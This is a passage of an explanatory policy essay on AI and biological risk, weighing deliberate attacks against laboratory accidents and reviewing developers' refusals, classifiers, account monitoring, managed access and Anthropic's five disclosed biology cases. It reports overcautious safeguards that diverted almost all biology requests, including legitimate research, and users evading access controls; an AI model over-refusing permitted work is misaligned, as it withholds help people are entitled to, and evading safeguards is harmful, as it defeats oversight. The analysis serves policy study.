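| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% a year | 1.5% a year | No, as worded |
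| *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* | Engineered pathogen that kills over 1% of humanity, by 2100 | 4% (superforecasters), 10.25% (specialists) | Not separated | No |

The argument needs a comparison of attacks with accidents in a world with advanced AI, and none of these sources provides one. Their figures allow only a rough comparison, because the definitions differ and Righetti leaves out states and larger groups. The accidental half of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range is 0.008% to 0.4% a year worldwide. Righetti's figure for lone wolves without AI, 0.15%, falls inside that range, so it doesn't clearly show that attacks were the greater danger before AI. Righetti's figure with AI, 1.0%, is well above the range, but the accident estimate dates from 2015. If AI has since multiplied accidents by two and a half, the top of the range would now be 1.0% as well.

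### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that laboratory escapes start a pandemic once every 200 years and kill a million people each time. Attackers succeed only once every 1,000 years, but they kill 20 million people because they choose the agent and where to release it. Escapes would then kill an average of 5,000 people a year, and attacks 20,000. Attacks would be the bigger problem even though they are five times rarer, because each one kills twenty times as many people.

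If an attack killed 2 million people instead of 20 million, and the other inputs stayed the same, attacks would kill an average of 2,000 people a year, fewer than accidents would. The two averages are equal when an attack kills 5 million people, because it is then five times as deadly as an escape but only a fifth as likely.

Suppose AI doubles the amount of laboratory work, and with it the number of escapes, while making successful attacks four times as frequent. These numbers are also invented.

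| Invented case | Expected deaths a year before AI | After AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escapes, 1 million deaths each | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Attacks, 20 million deaths each | 20,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Attacks, 2 million deaths each | 2,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |

If each attack kills 2 million people, accidents remain the greater danger after AI arrives, but AI adds more deaths through attacks than through accidents. An AI company could then reasonably concentrate on attackers, because it is mainly responsible for the danger its own models add. A health ministry has to deal with the whole danger and might well set different priorities.

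### Objections and replies

An escaped virus could do as much harm as one released deliberately. Esvelt told Congress that a single virus from a single place can kill more people than any nuclear weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite estimates of 4 million to 80 million deaths if an ordinary influenza virus escaped, and up to a billion if a modified one did. Scientists also choose their agents, as attackers do, and those who make a virus more transmissible to study it have selected the property that would make an escape so dangerous.

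Releasing a virus in several places may matter less than Esvelt suggests. Omicron spread across Europe in weeks without anyone releasing it in airports. If cases double every three days, starting with ten outbreaks instead of one gives the virus a head start of about ten days. That could be decisive while health officials still hope to contain the first cluster, but it makes little difference to the final size of an uncontained pandemic.

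Esvelt's better reply is that an attacker could release several different viruses. Each would need its own tests and vaccine, and an ordinary accident is very unlikely to involve more than one. But he also wrote in 2022 that nobody yet knew of a credible candidate for a new pandemic, and that most zealots could not do the research to find one, so they would have to wait for legitimate scientists to publish one. His main proposal to Congress was therefore to stop funding research to predict pandemic viruses, which could also let a very dangerous virus escape. So far, people worried about attacks would want much the same policy as people worried about accidents.

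AI could make attackers less dependent on published discoveries. CSIS judged in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that designing novel organisms was considerably beyond the most advanced AI systems of the time, though perhaps closer than it seemed.

Another objection is that hardly anyone both wants mass death and has the skill to cause it. In 2021, Esvelt estimated that 5,000 people could make a virus. He started with two million recent doctorates and assumed that one in twenty had the relevant training and that one in twenty of those had enough practice. A year later, using a different method, he suggested 30,000. Almost none of these people would want to use a virus as a weapon. Righetti assumes that about 0.3 per million of the laboratory biologists with doctorates who could make a virus would try to use it for harm in a given year. Drawing on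 past plots and a survey, Righetti also estimates that only 8% of those who put in a month of effort would still be working on it after a year.

80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* points out that not everyone who wants to use disease as a weapon wants the worst possible one. CNAS notes that terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly tried to carry out biological attacks, with limited success. Specialists do not all expect the extreme cases either. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, which covers the same forecasting tournament, biorisk experts predicted more biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000.

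Defenders of the argument answer that very few attackers are needed. Esvelt gives the example of a virus with a 5% chance of causing a pandemic that would kill 20 million people, so each attempt to release it would cause an expected one million deaths. Past failures may also be a poor guide to future attempts if the attackers lacked skill, because AI supplies skill. Sandbrink adds that more people may try once AI makes the work look achievable.

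The argument about what AI adds leaves out honest people, who also get uplift and are far more numerous. On Righetti's figures, the two million newly capable graduates would produce about one attempted attack every eight years. To take an invented share, suppose that one in 10,000 of them instead took up honest work with a dangerous virus. That would be 200 people, many without proper training in containment. Even if every attempted attack ended in a release, these 200 would cause releases just as often if each had a 1 in 1,700 chance of accidentally releasing the virus in a given year. Accidents would increase only in proportion to the amount of work if newcomers were as careful as the people already doing it, but GovAI's biosafety paper casts doubt on that. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that very few honest beginners have any reason to make a pandemic virus, whereas every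 attacker in the model is trying to make one.

Weapons programmes have accidents too. Righetti lists the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, as an accidental release. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use what is almost certainly the same event, which killed at least 66 people, to estimate how deadly biological warfare is. For state programmes, an accidental release may even be the main danger, since CNAS considers states unlikely to carry out large biological attacks in the near term. This objection weakens the case for misuse safeguards less than the others do, because an AI model that refuses to help a weapons programme makes both accidents and attacks by that programme less likely.

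The claim that attacks are the greater danger overall depends mostly on whether attackers can get something much deadlier than laboratories already hold, or several such agents at once. There is still little evidence that they can. If they can't, attacks and laboratory escapes would involve similar viruses, and whichever happened more often would do more harm. The claim about what AI adds depends on whether lack of skill is the main thing stopping would-be attackers. This part of the argument is better supported, and Righetti calls technical difficulty the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism. But if the main obstacle is that few people want to cause an epidemic, or that those who do lose patience, better tutoring will change less than the forecasts suggest.

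## The argument that accidents are neglected

One can argue that governments and AI companies do too little about accidents while accepting that a skilled attacker would kill more people than a careless technician would. The argument depends on where a little more effort would reduce the danger most. Current AI rules and safeguards hardly deal with accidents, so some cheap and useful measures may still be available.

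GovAI made this argument in August 2026, starting from three observations. Laboratory accidents are a persistent and well-documented source of harm in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. AI is enabling more people to do advanced biology, and more people are attempting it, which may raise the total risk of accidents. AI may also spread the work across more places and so increase the number of "grey zone" actors, who work at or beyond the edge of the usual safety rules.

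The grey zone matters because developers mostly design their safeguards to separate legitimate users from malicious ones, and a hobbyist or a newcomer with no biosafety training might pass any test of honesty. Such people also need little to get started. CSET found companies that ship genetic engineering kits to home addresses, auction sites that resell safety cabinets, and home scientists who grow bacteria in yogurt makers. Much of this is science education with harmless organisms, and the worry is about the few people who move on to dangerous ones.

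GovAI describes accidents as frequent but usually less severe, and misuse as rarer but often more severe. It calls biosafety the foundation of a layered defence, but says that biosafety cannot replace measures aimed at rare catastrophes. GovAI therefore objects mainly to how people divide their effort, and much less to the claim that attackers could do the most damage.

Others have made parts of the same case. In CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), Drexel and Withers wrote that policymakers had long underrated the risks from the routine work of well-intentioned scientists, even as high-risk laboratories and dangerous incidents became more common. Yet their most pressing concern about AI was that it could help non-state attackers, and none of their five recommendations deals with containment inside laboratories. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just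 misuse* (October 2026) describes accidental releases as "already a serious vulnerability" while AI-enabled research is expanding.

Some virologists think outsiders exaggerate the problem. In the satirical post *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) points out that institutions, local authorities and the federal government all regulate virology, and virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks. That is a fair description of a university virology department, but the rules have gaps elsewhere. Of the American oversight mechanisms that CSET reviewed in December 2024, only the select agent rules applied regardless of who funded the research. The main biosafety manual has no legal force. A privately funded laboratory working on an unlisted organism could fall outside all the binding rules on CSET's list.

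### How AI might cause more accidents

The simplest way AI could cause more laboratory accidents is by increasing the number of experiments. Suppose one experiment in 10,000 leads to an infection. A laboratory that goes from 1,000 experiments a year to 5,000 should then expect an infection every two years instead of every ten, assuming the risk per experiment stays the same. AI-run laboratories can do a lot of work, as AutoDNA's 11,000 steps show. Whether accidents have increased as a result is unknown, partly because accident reporting is patchy.

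AI may also change which experiments people do. Tom Inglesby told The Cipher Brief that a model might one day produce a design for the next pandemic virus, with a clear warning not to make it. A well-meaning scientist might then build the virus to find out whether it was as dangerous as predicted. Inglesby said there were no rules for turning digital designs into living organisms, only guidance in some countries. The scenario is hypothetical, but biologists routinely test predictions by making the thing predicted, and they have already done so with AI-designed bacteriophages, which are harmless to people.

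In the studies so far, AI has helped novices much more with computer work than with lab work. If newer models help more in the lab, more novices will get far enough to hurt themselves or others. They would probably have more accidents than trained staff, but this is still an inference.

Wrong advice has been easier to study. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 AI models on 765 multiple-choice questions about laboratory safety and 404 realistic scenarios. GPT-4o did best on the text-only questions, answering up to 86.55% correctly. No model scored above 70% at identifying hazards in the scenarios. The models averaged about 70% on the most common hazards but only 53% on improper operation, which is probably where a beginner most needs help. They did better in biology than in chemistry.

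GPT-4o-mini, a small model, scored highest at identifying hazards because it wrote long lists that included more of the right answers. When Zhou and colleagues made every model name the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o scored higher. A long list may not be much help to a technician who needs to know which hazard to deal with first.

These models are now well out of date, and current ones would probably score much higher. But better advice may not eliminate misplaced trust. In a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, which Zhou and colleagues also report, more than 10% regularly used language models for experimental design and details, and more than 30% rated their trust in the models' suggestions at 3 or more out of 5. That trust is limited, but people may check less as the answers improve, and then miss the rare bad one. The benchmark and the survey measure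 answers and attitudes, and neither connects an AI model to an actual injury.

Automated laboratories add a different problem because their software may have no information about a hazard that a person in the room would notice. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) gives the example of a centrifuge, which spins tubes at high speed and can turn a leak into a fine mist. Biosafety guidance recommends sealed rotors or safety cups. But a typical device's software interface doesn't show whether the rotor is sealed or what is in the tubes, so a program could send a valid command to spin an unsealed rotor full of virus. *PREVENT* (2025) describes similar gaps in robotic chemistry laboratories. The laser and force sensors on mobile robots don't detect small hazards such as spills, stray vials and contaminated gloves, and a robot may drop a vial without registering it.

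*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks criticising AutoDNA on this point: "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Haibo Chen, one of the scientists behind AutoDNA, replied that the laboratory would need its own biosafety and biosecurity plan, with steps that require human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments. The stakes are low for now, because AutoDNA's demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, without cells or animals, and people still had to step in after a few equipment failures. Engineers have good evidence that automated systems have blind spots, but most of it comes from chemistry, and it doesn't show how often those blind spots would lead to an infection.

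The claim that competition will make laboratories careless has the least evidence. CNAS suggests only that heavy investment "could be" creating such pressure, though it considers the risk especially high in China, where other features of the biotechnology sector also make damaging accidents more likely. Uber's disabled emergency brake shows that commercial pressure can lead to carelessness in another industry.

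There is also an economic reason to expect developers and policymakers to neglect accidents. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* contrasts contamination that temporarily closes a laboratory with an infectious release that spreads beyond it. The laboratory itself bears much of the cost of contamination. A release can keep harming people in other countries without any further action by the laboratory, and it is unclear which country's courts would hear the case or whose insurance would pay. A company that profits from working quickly and may never pay for an outbreak has too little reason to slow down.

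### How AI might prevent accidents

AI could also make laboratories safer. CSET lists the usual causes of laboratory infections as procedural errors, splashes and spills, needle punctures, animal bites and engineering failures. Most of these infect someone only if they are close to the sample. If a robot does the work, nobody is exposed to the needles or droplets, although a broken air filter could still let the organism out of the building.

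According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), robots are also more accurate than people at many well-defined tasks, and they don't get tired. Sensors and cameras can compare the actual state of the laboratory with the intended one. AutoDNA runs its instrument code in a simulation before using it on the real machines, which Turner thinks might catch mistakes such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. Automated workflows may stop at a failure that a person would have fixed by intuition. Stopping is annoying for the researchers, but it is often the safest thing to do.

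Better planning could help prevent accidents even in laboratories without robots. A hobbyist could ask a chatbot what containment an organism needs before ordering it. CSET notes that biological AI tools let researchers with little money skip certain experiments, and skipping an experiment removes its risk of infection.

These benefits are also mostly expectations so far, since showing that a robot measures liquids accurately does not show that it prevents infections. Even if the benefits are real, the total number of accidents could rise. If AI halved the risk of each experiment but laboratories ran three times as many, there would be 50% more accidents. Society would get more research for each accident, but someone living next to a laboratory would be in more danger than before. The risk per experiment would have to fall by two thirds to keep the total number of accidents the same.

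The safety benefits may also fail to reach the people who need them most. Well-funded laboratories, which usually have safety officers already, are likely to get robots and sensors first, while hobbyists get chatbots and continue to work by hand. Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, could narrow this gap by moving amateurs' work into professional facilities. However, CSET found in 2024 that cloud laboratories did not have to meet any biosecurity requirements, though many of the leading companies had adopted their own practices.

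### Measures that work against both

Governments can act before they know whether AI will raise or lower the accident rate, because some precautions against accidents also hinder attackers. CSET lays out the paths to an attack and to a laboratory accident side by side and shows where safeguards fit along each. The table gives some examples.

| Step | Attacker | Researcher | Example of a safeguard | Mainly works against |
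|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Decides to seek a weapon | Forms a hypothesis | Better ways to trace an agent to its source | Attacks |
| Planning | Looks for methods and suppliers | Does the same | Safety training for researchers | Accidents |
| Materials | Buys equipment and samples | Does the same | Tracking of dangerous materials | Both |
| Handling | Produces the agent and may turn it into a weapon | Runs experiments | Human review of experiments at cloud laboratories | Both |
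| Release | Spreads the agent on purpose | Has a spill, needle prick or animal bite | Intelligence and police work | Attacks |
| Release | As above | As above | Containment and good laboratory practice | Accidents |
| Spread | An outbreak may follow | An outbreak may follow | Early detection, tests and vaccines | Both |

Many measures that prevent accidents also prevent deliberate misuse, but not all do. For example, an attacker can ignore safety training, and the threat of arrest doesn't protect a scientist whose safety cabinet has failed. CSET therefore wants policymakers to specify which problem each measure is meant to address. It regards safeguards on AI models as one of many tools, and expects them to prevent only certain kinds of biological harm.

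GovAI sees somewhat more overlap between preventing accidents and preventing misuse. Safety training, physical containment and near-miss reporting mainly prevent accidents, but they also expose work done outside the required procedures. An inspector who finds an unregistered laboratory doesn't need to know at first whether it belongs to a hobbyist or a terrorist.

GovAI's four priority proposals build on this. One would make biosafety certification, or some similar assurance, a condition of managed access to AI models with sufficiently risky biological capabilities and to other controlled tools. Access would then require a check on the laboratory as well as the person. The proposal would not affect open-source tools, and it may not stop determined users of closed models. As Bettelheim and Owens reported, Anthropic concluded from its five cases that state actors of concern were associated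 with significant dual-use research and routinely evaded its access controls. Certification is more likely to help with an honest start-up that has never hired a safety officer.

GovAI also wants insurers, grant-makers and investors to consider biosafety standards before they commit money. This could reach some of the private research that conditions on federal grants don't cover. NTI explains that insurers can encourage safer practices through their prices and terms. It also notes that developers understand their models, scientists understand the aims of their projects, and laboratories run the work, so an insurer that questions only one of them will get a partial answer. Hobbyists may have neither an insurer nor an investor, so this approach could miss them.

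GovAI proposes physical containment standards for self-driving laboratories, with set conditions under which an experiment must stop for human review. Chen's answer to AutoDNA's critics included much the same idea. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* adds that an emergency stop has to be independent of the AI system, since a system that has misread the situation may fail to stop when it should. This proposal looks like the easiest of the four to adopt early, because few such laboratories exist and none of the published demonstrations has involved a dangerous pathogen.

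The remaining proposal is a central registry of incidents and near misses in AI-assisted biology, with a shared way of classifying them. It would build on existing systems, such as the reporting required of laboratories that hold select agents, but cover more organisations. People may not want to report their own mistakes, so CSET suggests no-fault reporting. If the registry also recorded how much work each laboratory did, researchers could test GovAI's central worry by comparing the rate of near misses in laboratories that use AI heavily with the rate in those that don't.

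## What AI developers can and cannot control

AI developers can read what people type and what their models answer, and they can refuse a request or close an account. But they cannot see what happens in a laboratory, repair its safety cabinet, or send a tired technician home. This suggests a practical reason for the focus on misuse that doesn't depend on whether attacks or accidents do more harm.

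Developers also have time to act before biological harm occurs. A hacker can use a model's output at once, but biological harm takes physical work in a laboratory, as SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out. A developer that withholds help at the planning stage may stop an attacker long before a pathogen is released. It could stop a careless scientist at the same stage only if it could tell who was careless.

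### How the four main controls work

A developer's most basic control is training its model to refuse certain requests. The trained model has only the information in the conversation, so it cannot verify that a user who claims to be a virologist is one, or that the well-equipped laboratory described in a prompt exists.

Developers choose how strict to make their models' refusals. OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for life scientists and trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). It still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. Other models have become stricter. SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities, found that some newer models score lower than older ones in the same family because they decline risky questions.

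Classifiers add a second check because they are separate from the model that answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company built one for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic wrote rules that distinguish permitted from restricted biology, then trained the classifier on data based on those rules. When the classifier flags a request, Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, answers instead.

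Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that diverted almost all biology requests to another model. It accepted many false alarms because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. An update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85%, mainly for everyday health questions, biology lessons and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

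This kind of classifier sorts requests by subject. Sorting them by motive would be much harder. Suppose 100,000 biologists use a model and one of them is planning an attack. A classifier that identified motives correctly 99% of the time would probably catch the attacker, but it would also flag about 1,000 honest biologists. Blocking a whole subject avoids the need to judge motives but denies help to everyone who works on it. It may also slightly reduce safety, since a question about how to contain a virus could go to the weaker model and get a worse answer.

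Account monitoring covers weeks or months of use, so it can reveal patterns that no single message shows. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI combines automated classifiers with information about the account and the customer, and specialists review some of the riskier activity. The company looks for signs of weapons work, hacking, unauthorised access and use that doesn't fit the customer's approved purpose. If it finds a problem, it can ask for information, restrict access or end it. Its list of warning signs doesn't include unsafe laboratory practice, which would often be hard to detect in a chat log anyway because few people mention lapses such as skipped safety training.

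Managed access begins with an application, so a developer can learn whatever an institution can put in writing. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends basing access decisions on the tool's risk and the kind of access the user would get. For example, a developer might let anyone download a harmless tool but offer a riskier one only online, where it can oversee use. NTI also wants access to be fair and thinks supervised online access could open these tools to more people. However, a developer still cannot watch what an approved user does in the laboratory or know whether the laboratory will be as well run next year.

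### The same request from three people

Suppose three people ask a model, in the same words, why their cultures of a dangerous virus keep dying. One is a careful virologist with a well-trained team and a recently tested safety cabinet. Another is a careless virologist who has not had the cabinet tested for years. The third works at a respected institute and secretly wants to start an outbreak.

| Control | Careful virologist | Careless virologist | Attacker |
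|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or classifier that blocks the subject | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Refusal or classifier that allows the subject | Gets help | Gets help | Gets help |
| Account monitoring | Looks normal | Looks normal | May stand out over time |
| Check on identity, employer and purpose | Passes | Passes | Passes, because the job is real |
| Check on the laboratory's biosafety | Passes | Fails, or gets the cabinet tested | Passes if the laboratory is a good one |

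Blocking the subject makes both accidents and attacks less likely, but it also denies help to the careful virologist. A check on identity and purpose would stop an attacker with no scientific job, but not this attacker, who has one. Only a check on the laboratory would distinguish between the two honest virologists.

A developer could help a careless virologist avoid accidents without visiting the laboratory, by having the model ask about containment before it answers or include safety advice in the answer. Users can lie in response to such questions, but a careless virologist has little reason to lie about a biosafety cabinet, unless they learn that the honest answer leads to a refusal, whereas an attacker has every reason to lie about purpose. Asking users questions is therefore probably more useful against accidents than against attacks. This is a problem for the view that developers concentrate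 on misuse because it is the problem they can do something about.

### Anthropic's five cases

The most detailed public record of these controls in use is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It contains the five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September. They appear under the heading of biological misuse, in the same document as Russian espionage, extortion and a network of fake dating apps. The people involved were working scientists:

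- In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The scientists appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.
- A researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan and analyse research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to its weakest models, and the company judged that they gave mostly clerical help.
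- A customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
- A researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for improving them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the molecules could also lead to paralysing agents.
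- A researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic writes of these scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The company told The New York Times that it could not determine whether the research was legitimate and had erred on the side of caution (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation".

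Anthropic could establish that the users were in places where it does not offer its services and had tried to hide this. In the two toxin cases, it banned the accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions. A false location is much easier to prove than a motive. However, a ban may not keep a user out. After Anthropic closed the accounts connected with the chikungunya case, the operator was back within days.

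Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A Biopreparat scientist could have answered questions about the work's purpose honestly and still misled the person asking, but would probably have known about physical conditions in the lab, such as whether the ventilation worked.

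Anthropic's account of the five cases mentions laboratory accidents only to note that the bird flu research "creates the opportunity for costly lab accidents". The company did have some information about the laboratories. Labels in the bird flu data suggested that the group had physical samples of the virus, and the orthopoxvirus application described access to high-containment facilities. These details indicate what a laboratory has or says it has, but they don't show how well its staff work.

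If the scientists meant no harm, their work could still hurt people through an accident or someone else's use of the results. On that reading, Anthropic gives one sentence to one of the two main dangers. Weapons programmes can also have accidents. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House's response to COVID-19, said in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that he worried most about "an accidental release from a deliberate program".

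Nothing Anthropic published shows that there was such a programme. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, made this point in the physician and journalist Céline Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). He said that the pathogens were current threats to public health, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. A military institute might also study them for defence, as the US military does with infectious diseases that could affect its troops. The scientists might have tried to get around Anthropic's restrictions for a secret programme, but they might equally have wanted the best available tools for their research and careers.

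Koblentz would judge whether the work was part of a weapons programme by looking at the researchers' publications, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country had an active programme. An AI company may find some of this in its records, but much of it is the sort of information intelligence agencies collect.

Other readers were less careful. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the company's models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic never claimed. NTI's David Stiefel, in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, wrote that there was now clear evidence that some people would try to misuse AI. That is true if misuse includes breaking a company's rules and hiding the purpose of the work, but the biology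 cases don't prove that anyone intended to harm people.

Anthropic's classifier allowed the toxin work by design, because the company had built it to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded from this case that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work with both good and bad uses, so a classifier cannot allow all the good uses while preventing the harmful ones. The company now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, with classifiers still restricting access to the most dangerous content.

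This weakens the simplest form of the control explanation, that companies deal with misuse because they can see it. Anthropic could see what people asked for and some of what they hid, but it could not see their intent or whether they had a safety cabinet.

### Who gets the blame

Developers may also care more about misuse because they expect to be held responsible for it. After a biological attack, investigators would look for the attacker's chat logs, and one helpful reply could draw much of the attention to the developer. Investigators of a laboratory accident would probably start with the laboratory's training records, equipment and managers. They might never ask about AI, especially if it had only helped the laboratory run more experiments.

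How courts would divide the blame is still unclear. None of the lawsuits against AI companies that NTI describes involves a laboratory. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle a case over a teenager's suicide. In March, a father sued Google over his son's suicide, and Google answered that it had designed its chatbot to discourage self-harm. In September, British Columbia accused OpenAI of failing to alert the police to threats on its platform before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

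The Tumbler Ridge allegation is the closest parallel to biological misuse, because it concerns a company's duties when its records contain signs of future violence. A company that finds a would-be bioterrorist in its logs and does nothing could face the same accusation. A government seems much less likely to accuse a company of ignoring signs that a customer's safety cabinet was overdue for a test.

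Developers also risk having to withdraw their products. In 2026, some people feared that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model and use it for hacking. According to SecureBio, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals' access, and the company withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them. The episode concerned cyberattacks, but it showed that any developer could lose a product over weak protection against attackers.

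SecureBio proposes giving developers some protection from liability if they let independent evaluators test their models for dangerous biological capabilities and then address the risks the evaluators find. This could make companies more willing to look for problems. But the proposal concerns capabilities that would help someone cause mass harm on purpose, so it would give developers another reason to prevent misuse but not accidents.

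OpenAI's contracts reflect similar concerns in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which sets the terms for organisations that want to use its main models for biology with fewer restrictions. Customers must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. They must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses their access in violation of the terms and a third party makes a claim. An accident during approved research would not obviously trigger that clause, though OpenAI's general contracts may deal with accidents in other ways.

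Reputation matters more because much of this work is voluntary. Tom Inglesby, whom Gounder quotes, praised Anthropic for catching the five attempts and publishing them, and NTI also praised the company's transparency. Inglesby added that no US policy required developers to check their models for biological risks at the level of national security. A company that disclosed five cases of poor containment among its customers would probably get less credit and might lose those customers.

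These incentives all favour work on misuse, but the evidence that they shaped company policy is circumstantial. Anthropic says its biology safeguards are strict because misuse could be catastrophic. A company that sincerely believed this would behave much like one that mostly feared lawsuits and bad publicity.

### What companies ask before they grant access

Managed access offers a way to test the control explanation. A company that only screens chats has little chance to learn about a laboratory. But when an institution applies for special access, the company can ask it any question and reject the application if it won't answer. If developers overlooked accidents only because they could not see into laboratories, we would expect them to ask about containment in the application.

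A developer can make biosafety part of its decision about who gets access to a model, and OpenAI does so in at least one programme. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that want less restricted models. Before granting access, the company considers "biosafety and security controls" along with the intended use. It does not say what evidence it wants, or whether poor containment would be enough for a rejection.

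Most of OpenAI's conditions for access to GPT-Rosalind concern people who might abuse that access. *Request access*, the application page for the model, requires an organisation to be doing legitimate research with clear public benefit. The organisation must also have a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, secure accounts and a named person responsible for safety and oversight. That person could be a biosafety officer, but OpenAI does not require one.

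OpenAI's stated criteria allow it to ask applicants for more. According to the system card, its reviewers also consider an applicant's "research and operational governance", and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says access is subject to "applicable safety and compliance requirements". Either phrase could cover containment. University laboratories in the United States can apply through a separate plan with its own conditions.

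The verification requirements for Trusted Access for Biology Research are similar. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation with an organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf, and their research must fit the organisation's mission. The terms also call for a named person to watch for insider threats. They list biosafety among the permitted uses of the models, but the stated verification requirements do not include it. OpenAI can ask for further documents at any time, so it may check more than this in practice.

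Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. The company's brief description of it leaves unclear whether applicants have to show anything about their laboratories. In its account of the five cases, Anthropic called for "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy", but not for evidence of containment.

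The difficulty of checking answers does not explain why questions about biosafety are so rare. OpenAI checks a GPT-Rosalind applicant's government ID and basic business details, but at least initially it relies on the applicant to certify that much of the rest is accurate. An applicant could also certify that its staff have had safety training, or send an approval from its institutional biosafety committee, the local panel that reviews risky experiments at many American institutions. Applicants could answer these questions falsely, but they can also do that when asked about insider threats.

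Developers have good reasons for leaving containment to others. They do not employ laboratory inspectors, and many of their customers work only on computers, so questions about safety cabinets would be irrelevant to them. Established laboratories already answer to their own committees and, for the most dangerous organisms, to regulators. Asking about containment might also increase a developer's legal risk if it approved a laboratory after reading about its poor ventilation and a virus then escaped. GovAI's proposal for biosafety certification would avoid some of these problems because an outside body would judge the laboratory.

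The limits of developers' control therefore explain the focus on misuse well for refusals and classifiers, but less well for managed access. OpenAI has shown that it can consider biosafety, yet its conditions for GPT-Rosalind give much more attention to insiders and stolen accounts than to it. SecureBio notes that companies make these decisions largely on their own, so they could change the conditions without waiting for a new law.

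Anthropic gives more attention to biosafety in its own laboratory, which it opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), the company says the laboratory works only at biosafety levels 1 and 2 and does not handle pathogens that can infect humans. Human scientists do all the practical work. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic describes no outside oversight of the laboratory. The laboratory's limits fit the idea that companies attend to accidents where they control the work. But a company could also ask its customers what biosafety levels they work at and which pathogens they handle, without inspecting anything.

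## Why misuse is easier to test for than accidents

A company that has to decide within weeks whether to release a model can measure some aspects of misuse risk. It can give the model a virology exam, or watch people attempt a task with and without the model, and compare the results with a threshold. It has no similar test for predicting how many laboratory infections the model will cause. One explanation for the focus on misuse is therefore that people concentrate on the risks they can measure.

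The explanation is plausible, but concern about misuse seems to have come before good tests for it. In 2023, small groups of students asked chatbots to help them plan a biological attack, and the researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this exercise did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary internet search. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives other reasons for the company's focus on biology: a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA and standard laboratory kits have made materials easier to get. The tests may still have helped to keep attention on attackers, because every new model brings a new set of scores.

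### How a misuse test works

A misuse test starts with a threat model, a specific account of who might cause harm and how AI would help them. A common one is a science graduate with little laboratory experience who tries to rebuild a known virus. Testers can't ask anyone to make smallpox, so they choose a safer task that needs some of the same knowledge or skill. They also need a comparison group, usually people who have the internet but no AI, and a threshold, set in advance, for what result to treat as a warning.

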